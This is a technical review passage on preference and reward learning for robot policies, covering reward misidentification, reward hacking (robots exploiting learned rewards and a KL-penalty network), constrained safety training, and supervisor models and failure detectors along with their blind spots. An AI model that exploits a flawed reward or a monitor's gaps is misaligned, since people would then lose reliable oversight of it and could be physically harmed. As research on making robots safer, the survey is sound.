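A reward model can predict people's answers accurately for the wrong reason. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front. Let *x* be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The right reward falls as |*x*| increases, but a reward that falls as *x* increases gives the same ranking for all clips in which the spoon stays in front of the mouth. If the spoon moves past the mouth, the right reward starts to fall while the other keeps rising. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

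Tien and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, then compared robots trained on those models with robots trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

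The learned rewards gave higher scores to these failed robots than to the successful ones, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the result. In the reaching task, high joint speeds had been slightly more common in good attempts, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

Missing information also hurt performance. When the feeding reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A household reward model given the position of a cup but no information about the tea inside could fail in the same way.

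Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy close to familiar behaviour by adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. Performance got worse, which they attribute to the extra network that estimated the penalty, because the policy could exploit that network too. Removing irrelevant inputs helped with reaching. For the scratching robot, more data and a larger network were not enough, but performance improved drastically when the reward model received an explicit signal for whether a scratch had occurred.

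These reward models learned from a fixed set of comparisons, while in SkiP a person keeps judging the robot's latest behaviour. A person who saw the spoon go behind the head would presumably object in the next round. Tien and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of repeated questioning, and their labels came from programs too, so the study doesn't show how often human feedback would catch such errors in time.

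### Opening the wrong drawer

Recent robot reward models score camera images against a verbal instruction, so developers can use them on new tasks without collecting new preferences. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, Robometer, as the reward for training a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The robot's success rate rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, but the share of attempts in which it failed and opened the upper drawer rose from 14.1% to 25.0%. When the reward was the simulator's measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 percentage points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

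Developers usually check whether the reward model separates successes from failures and whether the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The overall figure hid this problem because most failures were aimless and scored low.

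The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why both outcomes grew. It multiplies each outcome's share by *e*<sup>score/α</sup> and then rescales the shares. The calculation below assumes that every attempt receives its group's average score, and uses α = 0.5 as an example.

| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Share after, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
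| Wrong drawer opened | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

Under a strong penalty, any outcome that scores above the overall average of 0.32 becomes more common. The wrong drawer therefore becomes more common even when success ranks slightly above it, because both outcomes replace aimless attempts.

A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect. A real arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after training on task completion. With 120 attempts for each, the uncertainty range for the difference is about 4 to 25 percentage points.

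In tests that closely resemble skill reuse, Luo and colleagues froze the policy's network and trained only a selector that picked one of 24 noise sequences, much as a high-level policy picks *z*. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 training runs across the drawer task and a block-stacking task. In two of the drawer runs, the selector converged on the highest-scoring sequences, wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and success fell. Freezing the skills therefore doesn't protect a robot from a reward that favours using them wrongly.

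Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. The robot makes 120 to 512 attempts, somebody sorts them by outcome, and the reward model scores them. If the wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make wrong-object attempts more common. The check's predictions held in all nine studies where the researchers fully retrained a policy, and seven of the nine were made in advance. The check only covers kinds of failure that somebody has named, so a household could use it for tilted cups only after deciding that tilting counts as a failure.

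They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, a program returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, renders the images again and uses Robometer to score the attempt again. This lowers the average score for opening the wrong drawer from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures fell to 10.8%, and the success rate was about the same as after ordinary Robometer training. The fix wouldn't help when the robot carries a cup carelessly, because the instruction mentions the cup.

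### Vision-language models as labellers

A general vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can also save human effort by answering the comparison questions. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) combines two rewards. For the first, a language model writes several candidate reward programs, and CoRe keeps the one that agrees best with the preference labels. For the second, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labels comparisons of short videos, and a neural network learns a reward from them.

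Choosing programs by how well they agree with preferences is meant to prevent shortcuts. In a hammering task, for example, a reward based mainly on how far the nail has moved can teach the robot to strike the nail with the hammer's handle. With at most 500 labels per task, CoRe reached an average success rate of 99.0% on seven simulated tasks, including hammering. On a real arm, the policies trained in simulation succeeded in 80% of 20 hammering attempts, compared with 35% for the best alternative.

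The labels were much less reliable. Gemini chose the right video in 51.5% of comparisons, chose the wrong one in 15.0%, and gave no preference in 33.5%. When it did choose, it was right about 77% of the time. The right video was the one in which more of the task was complete, so the test doesn't measure agreement with people. The paper also compares CoRe with a "Human" score of 99.3%, but this figure matches the average for the benchmark's hand-written reward and doesn't come from training on human labels.

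Ni and colleagues also made the robot arm transparent in the images to reduce the model's mistakes. This helps a labeller judge whether a nail went in, but it hides most of the arm's movement, so the labeller can't object to a dangerous motion it doesn't see, such as an elbow swinging past a child.

The test closest to carrying a cup was moving a glass of water along a straight line without spilling much. CoRe scored −30.0, better than the other automatic methods but worse than the hand-written reward, which scored −18.3. The written instruction mentioned spilling, so even this task didn't test whether CoRe can learn a wish that people leave unstated.

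Such models can fail badly when asked for a score instead of a comparison. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot trained only on a vision-language model's scores earned increasing predicted reward but never achieved the task, because the model often reported success too early. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer successfully. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instruction can also produce contradictory rewards for the same movement.

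### Corrections that teach limits

People can also correct a robot while it moves. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use corrections to learn a constraint, so the robot can't trade safety for progress as it can when both are part of one reward. Their robot plans a short movement ξ, carries out the first step and plans again. Each plan must satisfy

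$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le0$$

The functions φ describe the plan, for example the position and tilt of a watering pot, and the robot has to learn the weights θ. A person gives a direction, such as "up" or "left", but not how far to move. The method assumes that moving in this direction would improve the plan under the constraint the person has in mind, so it discards all weights for which it wouldn't. Its next guess for θ is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region.

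This choice guarantees that each correction removes at least 1/*r* of the remaining volume. With ten weights, 22 corrections leave less than a tenth of the original volume, since 0.9<sup>22</sup> is about 0.098. If no weights in the initial region fit the person's corrections, the guesses move towards the region's edge, and the program can report that its description of safety is inadequate. SkiP has no comparable way to warn that a reward model over *s* and *z* can't express what somebody wants.

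Fifteen people tested the method, the only one in this group with a proper user study. In two simulated games, they taught a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in each game, with about 16 corrections per success. They also pushed a real arm by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving, and succeeded in 84.0% of trials with about seven corrections. A pour counted as a success if the participant was satisfied and more than 50 grams of water reached the sink, so the experimenters didn't measure spills directly.

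The learned constraint described only the top edge of the gate, because all the drone's targets lay above the gate and people corrected it mainly near that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a new target lies below the gate. They recommend more varied training tasks, which a household would also need before relying on a learned constraint for a new chore.

Mistaken corrections caused most of the failed trials. A wrong "up" correction can rule out the correct weights, and later corrections can't bring them back. Xie and colleagues suggest letting each correction rule out slightly fewer weights or screening out likely mistakes, but they had not tested either.

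## Preference training of large pretrained robot policies

In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the skill library and the policy are the same network. SkiP could learn a reward for a new task without changing its decoder, but preference training of a VLA usually changes the weights that produce the movements. It therefore alters the behaviour prior and affects every later task that starts from it.

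Papers on preference training use "alignment" to mean three different things. When a household asks a robot for a cup of tea, the robot succeeds at the task if the tea arrives, gets the manner right if it carries the cup the way the household likes, and avoids harm if nobody is scalded. A robot can improve at one of these while getting worse at another, and most experiments measure only task success.

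### Preference training without a reward model

The usual method comes from language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(*r*/β) and divides by *Z*. They solve that formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

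Here *x* is the prompt or the robot's situation, *y* is the answer or behaviour, π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before preference training, and β is the price of departing from it. *Z* is expensive to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt share the same *Z*, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

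$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

Here *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred behaviour, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the rejected one, and σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>). Developers can minimise this loss on a fixed set of labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

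Suppose a model keeps the cup level in 70% of transfers and tilts it in 30%, and nine people in ten prefer the level transfer. The reward gap that fits these answers is log 9. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when the odds of a level transfer are nine times as high as before, which raises its share to 95%. At β = 2, the odds triple and the share rises to 87.5%.

If everyone prefers the level transfer, the loss keeps falling as the probability of tilting approaches zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty for departing from the pretrained policy then doesn't limit how far the policy moves, and the result depends on when the developers stop training. The loss also depends only on the relative probability of the two behaviours. Training can therefore reduce it by making both less likely, provided the probability of the tilted transfer falls proportionally more, and the freed probability goes to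 movements that nobody compared.

A variant called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, from *KTO* (2024), needs only a label on each single behaviour, acceptable or unacceptable. It borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out its formula. With *r* = log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), the value of an example is

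$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big)&\text{if acceptable}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)&\text{if unacceptable}\end{cases}$$

Training maximises the average value, which rises as acceptable behaviours become more likely than under the old model and unacceptable ones less likely. The weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> set how much acceptable and unacceptable examples count, and *z*<sub>0</sub> is the reference point.

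This value has an upper limit, unlike the term SAFER uses to make unsafe actions less likely. With β and λ<sub>U</sub> at 1 and *z*<sub>0</sub> at 0.1, halving the probability of an unacceptable movement raises its value from 0.52 to 0.69. Cutting the probability to a hundredth of the original raises the value to 0.99, and another hundredfold cut adds less than 0.01. Training therefore does little to further reduce the probability of a movement that is already rare. *KTO* reports experiments only on language models, where these simpler labels worked as well as pairs or better.

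### How movements differ from sentences

A language model can write two answers to the same prompt for a person to compare, but a robot that has dropped a cup can't return to the moment before and try another grip. People could compare two separate attempts, but these rarely start alike, and when they don't, *Z* no longer cancels. Suppose the cup was already in the gripper at the start of the preferred attempt but behind a kettle at the start of the rejected one. DPO leaves out the difference between the two values of *Z*, so it credits the robot's movements for the easier start. It can also credit them for luck, such as when a tilted cup happens not to spill.

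The third difference is the way many VLAs represent actions. They divide each range of motion into numbered bins and predict a bin as if it were a word. If the right bin is number 100, the usual training loss treats bins 101 and 200 as equally wrong, even though bin 101 would put the gripper only slightly off target and bin 200 could swing it across the table.

### Learning from the moment somebody takes over

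*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed around these differences. The researchers first fine-tune OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, on expert demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task while an operator watches and takes over with a hand controller if the robot struggles.

A program labels the robot's last ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions, including the operator's corrections, as desirable. Nobody has to compare two attempts or recreate a starting position.

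This saves a lot of work, but it treats an operator's silence as approval. If the operator lets a hurried transfer pass, every action in it becomes a positive example. The ten-action window can also miss the cause of a failure. It covers half a second at 20 actions per second, the rate of the real-robot demonstrations, so a poor grip on the cup several seconds earlier would keep its positive label.

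Each training batch consists of 50% expert actions, 25% corrections and 25% undesirable actions, because takeovers would otherwise be too rare. The update uses the Kahneman-Tversky value, with the KL divergence between the new and old models as *z*<sub>0</sub>. A larger *z*<sub>0</sub> lowers the value of desirable actions but raises that of undesirable ones, so Xia and colleagues' description of it as a penalty for moving away from the old model fits only the desirable actions.

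To deal with the mismatch between bins and motion, they convert the model's predicted bins back into a movement and measure its distance *l<sub>i</sub>* from the recorded one. They then set the weights for each example in the batch:

$$w_i=\frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j},\qquad \lambda_D=1-e^{-\beta_D w_i},\qquad \lambda_U=e^{-\beta_U w_i}$$

A desirable action gets more weight the further the model's own movement is from it, while an undesirable action gets more weight the closer the movement is, since the robot is then about to repeat the mistake. With both β values at 1, two examples with errors of 0.3 and 0.1 would get weights of 0.53 and 0.22 if desirable, and 0.47 and 0.78 if undesirable.

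After the update, the robot resumes its tasks and the cycle repeats, with the updated model as the new reference. Over many rounds, it is mainly the expert data in each batch that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

On four simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each, average success rose from 40.5% to 48%. Simply imitating the corrections gave 39% to 39.5%. DPO did worst, at 37%, probably because its rejected actions were made by adding random noise to the model's predictions and didn't resemble real mistakes. Without the new weights, the paper's method averaged 44.5% across the four task results, although the paper reports 43.5%. Most of the gap between that average and the full method's 48% comes from one coffee-making task, so the evidence that the weights help is modest.

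The results on hardware were stronger. A real arm learned to fit a square piece over a stick, using 100 demonstrations and 20 attempts with human help. Its success rate rose from 65% to 85% in the familiar set-up and from 25% to 55% when the stick stood in new positions. With a different tablecloth it succeeded only 30% of the time, up from 10%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

Xia and colleagues also checked whether training on changed scenes damaged the original skills, which matters for any reusable prior. On three original simulated tasks, average success rose from 39.3% to 45.3% with their method and fell to 30.7% after ordinary imitation of the same data. It fell to 33.3% with DPO, which also compares the new model with the old one, so a reference model alone doesn't prevent forgetting. The experiments didn't record how the robot moved or whether it damaged anything.

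### Preferences that a program writes

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method that also starts from OpenVLA, applies DPO to whole attempts and does count collisions. It adds up the log probability ratios of all the actions in an attempt and compares the totals for a preferred and a rejected attempt from the same starting state.

GRAPE derives its preferences from automated scores rather than human judgments. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage, for example to penalise collisions. GRAPE then scores each attempt by combining these costs, whether the attempt succeeded, and the attempt's probability under the VLA. It pairs the best-scoring attempts with the worst.

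The third ingredient raised the success rate in simulation from 38.6% to 43.1%. But it gives higher scores to behaviour that the model already produces often. If operators usually tilted the cup, the labels meant to correct tilting would be biased towards it.

Zhang and colleagues combine the stage costs by multiplying *e*<sup>−*C*</sup> over the stages, which they say captures how early stages affect later ones. The product equals *e* raised to minus the sum of the costs, so a collision counts the same whichever stage it happens in.

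By changing the thresholds in the cost functions, they trained separate versions for safety, speed and task completion:

| Training objective | Collisions, real arm | Success, real arm | Collisions, simulation | Success, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 34.6% | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| Safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| Speed | 58.5% | 51.7% | 57.5% | 38.5% |
| Task completion | 38.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |

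On the real arm, training for speed raised the success rate by 17 percentage points, but collisions also became more common. A developer who looked only at success would have called this version better aligned. Training for safety reduced collisions in both settings, but they were still frequent.

Separate averages for success and collisions also don't show how often the robot succeeded without a collision. If the collision rate is the share of attempts with a collision, the safety version on the real arm succeeded without one in somewhere between 24% and 54% of attempts. For the task-completion version the range is 20% to 58%, so the table isn't enough to determine which version a household should choose.

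In simulation, success rates also rose on unfamiliar objects, shapes and instructions, by 9 to 21 percentage points. The collision rates aren't broken down this way, so it is unclear whether collision avoidance also improved in these cases.

*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment" in yet another sense. In a hierarchical VLA, one network breaks an instruction into short steps in words and another turns each step into movement. The goal is for the words to match the movement, so that a person who reads "move the green circle" can rely on it. A separate network scores how well sampled pairs of words and movements fit together, and the highest- and lowest-scoring pairs become a preference pair. The training loss, SimPO, resembles DPO but has no reference model, which saves memory but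 removes the explicit tie to earlier behaviour.

After this training, the movements were about as far from the recorded ones as after supervised training alone, with average errors of 0.163 and 0.164. Both models predicted movement poorly, since the direction of their predicted movements had almost no relation to the recorded direction. The written steps shared fewer words with human descriptions after this training, although a measure of meaning barely changed. The study didn't measure task success or harm. Even a perfect match between words and movement would make a robot's behavior easier to understand without making the robot more careful.

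### Practice, corrections and speed

Amin and colleagues train π*<sub>0.6</sub> on both human corrections and the robot's own practice. In their training method, RECAP, people mark each attempt as a success or a failure rather than making comparisons. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end, and a large negative number for failure. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and an action has a high advantage if it brings success closer than the network predicted.

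The model's extra input for advantage is a short text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". By Bayes' rule, the probability that an action *a* counts as an improvement *I* is proportional to the ratio in brackets, which leads to the improved policy

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid I,o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

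where *o* is what the robot observes. At β = 1 this reduces to π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*|*I*, *o*), so the operators only have to request a positive advantage. RECAP always labels human corrections positive, which assumes that the expert's corrections are good.

Rewarding speed affects how the robot performs a task. Suppose that all 300 hurried cup transfers exceed the advantage threshold, along with 300 of the 700 careful ones. Requesting a positive advantage would then raise the share of hurried transfers from 30% to 50%. People could prevent this by marking hurried transfers as failures.

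Amin and colleagues tested a stricter definition of success on a robot that often folded T-shirts with the collar facing down. They counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that practice can remove a competent but unwanted habit, if somebody has noticed the habit and can tell from the result whether it occurred.

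On varied laundry and espresso tasks, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Spilling coffee or dropping the filter holder counted as a failure, so the success rate reflects some kinds of harm, but the results don't separate these from other failures. The comparisons tested each specialised model on the task it had practised, so they don't show whether a habit corrected on one task would stay corrected on another.

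RECAP also did better than advantage-weighted regression, which weights recordings much as SkiP does. On the same laundry data, the weighted version reached a reasonable success rate but worked more slowly than RECAP. π<sub>0.7</sub> has separate labels for quality and speed, so a designer could in principle ask for careful work without asking for fast work.

### Following one person's wishes

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERO-PeRM* to measure whether a VLA does a job the way a particular person wants, which success rates can't show. It covers 312 simulated tasks and 37 preferences of three kinds. Some concern motion, such as keeping away from an object, and some concern a skill, such as picking up a mug by its handle. Others follow from a user profile. For example, a person who likes to protect table surfaces would want the mug on a coaster.

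The benchmark scores task success and preference satisfaction separately. Each attempt gets a satisfaction grade of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and a failed task gets 0. Before preference training, π<sub>0.5</sub> could evidently do the tasks but mostly did not do them the way the person wanted. It completed 100% of the tasks with a skill preference but scored only 25% for satisfaction. On tasks with a motion preference, it completed 97.5% and scored 24.4% for satisfaction.

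Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π<sub>0.5</sub> on demonstrations that followed the preferences. This was ordinary supervised training without comparisons or rejected examples.

| Training and test | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.7% | 37.9% |
| Preference demonstrations, familiar layouts | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Preference demonstrations, new layouts | 37.5% | 28.4% |
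| Preference demonstrations, wishes worked into the context | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| Mixed with ordinary demonstrations, wishes worked into the context | 72.8% | 70.1% |

The model learned the preferences well in familiar rooms, but satisfaction fell by about two thirds with the same tasks and preferences in a new layout, which is the most relevant result for a reusable skill library. Most of the drop came from failed tasks, but the average grade among successes also fell from 0.97 to 0.76, so some of the preference was lost too.

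More varied layouts helped more than extra demonstrations in the same layouts. Adding demonstrations of the same scenes without any preference did too, probably because the model could then distinguish movements due to the preference from those due to the room.

The order of training also mattered. A model fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations first and preferences afterwards completed only 52.3% of tasks when nobody stated a preference, compared with 91.0% for a model trained on a mixture of the two. However, satisfaction with motion preferences was 66.1% for the mixture, compared with 85.4% for a model trained on preferences alone.

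In the last two rows of the table, the wish is part of the surrounding context, and sometimes the prompt only implies it. For example, a prompt might mention that a mug has just come out of the microwave, implying that the robot should hold it by the handle. This comes closer to human intent than an explicit command, but someone still has to state the clue in words.

Preferences were hard to combine and separate. A model trained on two preferences separately satisfied both together in 25.0% of attempts. A model trained on one preference alone and on both together never satisfied the other preference by itself. When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot completed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%.

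The benchmark prioritises the task in such conflicts. That is reasonable when the preference is for a favourite coaster, but wrong when it is a safety limit. If somebody has told the robot to stay away from the stove and the cup is on the stove, leaving the cup there may be the right choice.

Li and colleagues also selected the preferences in advance instead of collecting them from real users. They included only preferences that a program could check, and generated the demonstrations automatically. Fifteen people rated the preferences 8.35 out of 10 for plausibility, but the study didn't include people living with the robot or changing their minds about what they wanted.

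### Training with a limit on harm

Preference training lets a large enough gain in one respect outweigh harm in another. Constrained training tries to rule this out. The best-known version for VLAs is SafeVLA, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes as a constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_{j,t}\Big]\le d_j,\qquad j=1,\dots,m$$

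The reward *r* measures progress on the task, each cost *c<sub>j</sub>* measures one kind of harm, *d<sub>j</sub>* is the limit on that cost, and γ discounts later steps. SafeVLA also defines what counts as unsafe behaviour and provokes it in training so that the costs can measure it.

The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve this problem, penalizes the policy for each unit of cost. The penalty per unit rises while the cost exceeds its budget and falls while the cost is below it, much as SPiRL adjusts its penalty weight. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this treats safety as a soft objective. The adjustable penalty is stricter than a fixed one because it keeps rising until the average cost meets the budget, but the budget limits only the average. For example, a limit of one broken cup per hundred trips would allow a robot to break a cup on every trip in one household, as long as it broke none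 in 99 others.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that the Lagrangian approach often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious, and replaces it with a method from control theory called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. In simplified form, let *h*(*s*) be the margin between the robot's state and the nearest harm, with negative values once the harm has happened. The method estimates the smallest margin the robot would ever reach if it did its best to stay safe:

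$$V(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge0}\,h(s_t)$$

If the arm is swinging a pan of hot oil towards the dog and can't stop in time, *V* is already negative, even though the pan is still half a metre away and *h* is positive. ShieldVLA trains the policy to pursue the task while it can continue safely and to recover when the robot approaches the boundary. This addresses the danger that one skill leaves the next without a safe action. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, ShieldVLA reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

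These are the clearest gains in avoiding harm for VLAs so far, and they came without a loss in task success. But *V* is a learned estimate, so ShieldVLA can't guarantee that the boundary is in the right place. A vision-language model provides the training signal for *V* by scoring images against a written safety rubric, and people influence the limit only through that rubric. Vision-language models sometimes mistake a failed task for a completed one, and they could misjudge a near miss in the same way.

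*SafeDojo* (2026) trains the VLA inside a learned video model to reduce the risk of accidents during training. The model predicts what the cameras would see after each action and how unsafe the result would be. The robot can learn from a simulated collision instead of a real one, but it can't learn to avoid a spill that the model fails to predict.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) focuses on the gap between success and safety in these models. For now, a constrained VLA still chooses its actions from learned probabilities in a new kitchen. *VLSA* therefore leaves the model's training unchanged and adds a separate layer that enforces explicit limits on the robot's movements while it works.

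## Checking skills before reuse and supervising them in use

Oversight means that people or programs check a robot's behaviour and can stop, correct or refuse to run it. Oversight can deal with faults that training left in the behaviour prior, even if nobody removes them. Checks can happen before a skill is reused for a new task and while the robot works. Developers can later add people's corrections to the training data.

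### Testing a skill before reuse

Testing the cup-carrying skill in the kitchen where operators recorded it covers few of the conditions under which a robot may reuse it. In a new task, the robot may run the skill in a room it has never seen, or with a pan of hot oil in its gripper instead of a cup. It may also start the skill with its arm wherever another skill left it, and skills that are safe alone can cause harm when run in sequence.

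Even a perfect test result leaves room for failure. If a skill fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099$$

So 300 flawless trials still allow a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, a robot that carries 20 cups a day would drop one every five days. The upper limit on the failure rate after flawless trials is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. It therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a breakage to show that the robot breaks a cup on no more than 1 in 1,000 trips, the operators' rate in the earlier example. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and if the developers respond by retraining the skill, they have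 to start counting again.

The limit also applies only to the mix of situations tested. Suppose testers run each of the 300 combinations of ten objects, six rooms and five preceding skills once, without a failure. The average failure rate across them is then probably below 1%. But one success with a knife in the nursery rules out only failure rates above 95% for that combination. Testers should therefore repeat the few combinations in which a failure would hurt somebody.

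### How well models recognise danger

Some situations, such as a robot handing hot coffee to a child, are too dangerous to test in repeated physical trials. Benchmarks of "semantic safety" show a model a description, picture or video of a hazard and ask what it would do. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series of benchmarks began with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which also proposed automatic ways to write and amend rules of conduct for robots.

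Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues based the next edition, ASIMOV-2.0, on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), they tested the leading general-purpose models of September 2025.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Naming the likely injury from a text | 92.3% correct, average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judging from a text whether it would be severe | 88.7% correct, same average |
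| Judging how a proposed action changes the risk | 74% correct, best models |
| Judging how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% correct, best models |
| Respecting a robot's physical limits when pointing at objects | 38.6% to 75% violations, depending on the model |

The models were better at recognising a danger described in words than at predicting how an action would affect it. They were also worse at recognising risks in videos than in text, with accuracy gaps of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. A robot supervisor needs both of these weaker abilities, because it watches through cameras and has to judge actions.

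In the test of physical limits, a model is given a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and must point at the objects in a picture that it may handle. Pointing at a forbidden object counts as a violation, so a model that pointed at nothing would score perfectly. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 further examples and got the lowest violation rate of the models they tested. The training didn't significantly change how accurately the model pointed, which suggests that it hadn't just stopped pointing. But the new examples came from the same automatic generator as the test, so the gain may be smaller with photographs from real homes.

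*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the latest edition, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July 2026. ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model that supervises a VLA and can decline to run it. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operational limits, stopping the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close, not giving the VLA tasks it probably can't do, and asking for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

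*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a supervising model of this kind. In the company's own tests, it halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear. It had more trouble judging how far a task had progressed, choosing the right one of five levels 57.4% of the time. It located key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 30 millilitres a second, that is about 29 millilitres too much or too little.

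Refusal is often the wrong response to a risk. Someone who asks a robot to clear a table with a half-full glass on it wants the robot to proceed carefully. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) therefore scores models on six kinds of response, including asking a clarifying question, continuing under an explicit safety constraint, recovering from a failure and calling for human help. The model must also name the source of the risk and the next action, which makes it harder to get full marks by guessing.

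### Setting an alarm threshold

These benchmarks test judgement, but a supervisor also has to notice when a movement is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) uses the internal features a VLA computes just before producing an action. These features tend to be similar across failed attempts at different tasks, so a small network can learn to compute a failure score from them. People only need to label each training attempt as a success or a failure, not mark when it started to go wrong.

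The alarm threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The developers collect successful attempts and calculate their average score μ<sub>*t*</sub> at each moment *t*. They then add a margin *h<sub>t</sub>*:

$$\delta_t=\mu_t+h_t$$

The margin is just wide enough that a share 1 − α of successful attempts should never cross the threshold δ<sub>*t*</sub>. With α = 0.1, at most about one successful attempt in ten triggers a false alarm. A higher α lowers the threshold, so the detector catches more failures, and catches them earlier, but also interrupts more successful attempts. The guarantee limits only the rate of false alarms, not the rate of missed failures, and it depends on new attempts resembling the ones used for calibration.

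On tasks the SAFE detector hadn't trained on, it scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success about 78% of the time, averaged over four simulated set-ups, compared with 74% for the best alternative. SAFE takes less than a millisecond per prediction and can raise the alarm early in a failing attempt. In two examples on a real arm, however, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, which would be too late to prevent a spill if the robot were holding a full cup.

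SAFE also relies on the labels to define failure. If a hurried transfer is labeled a success, the network learns to give such transfers low failure scores. During calibration, a transfer labeled this way also helps set the threshold those scores must stay below.

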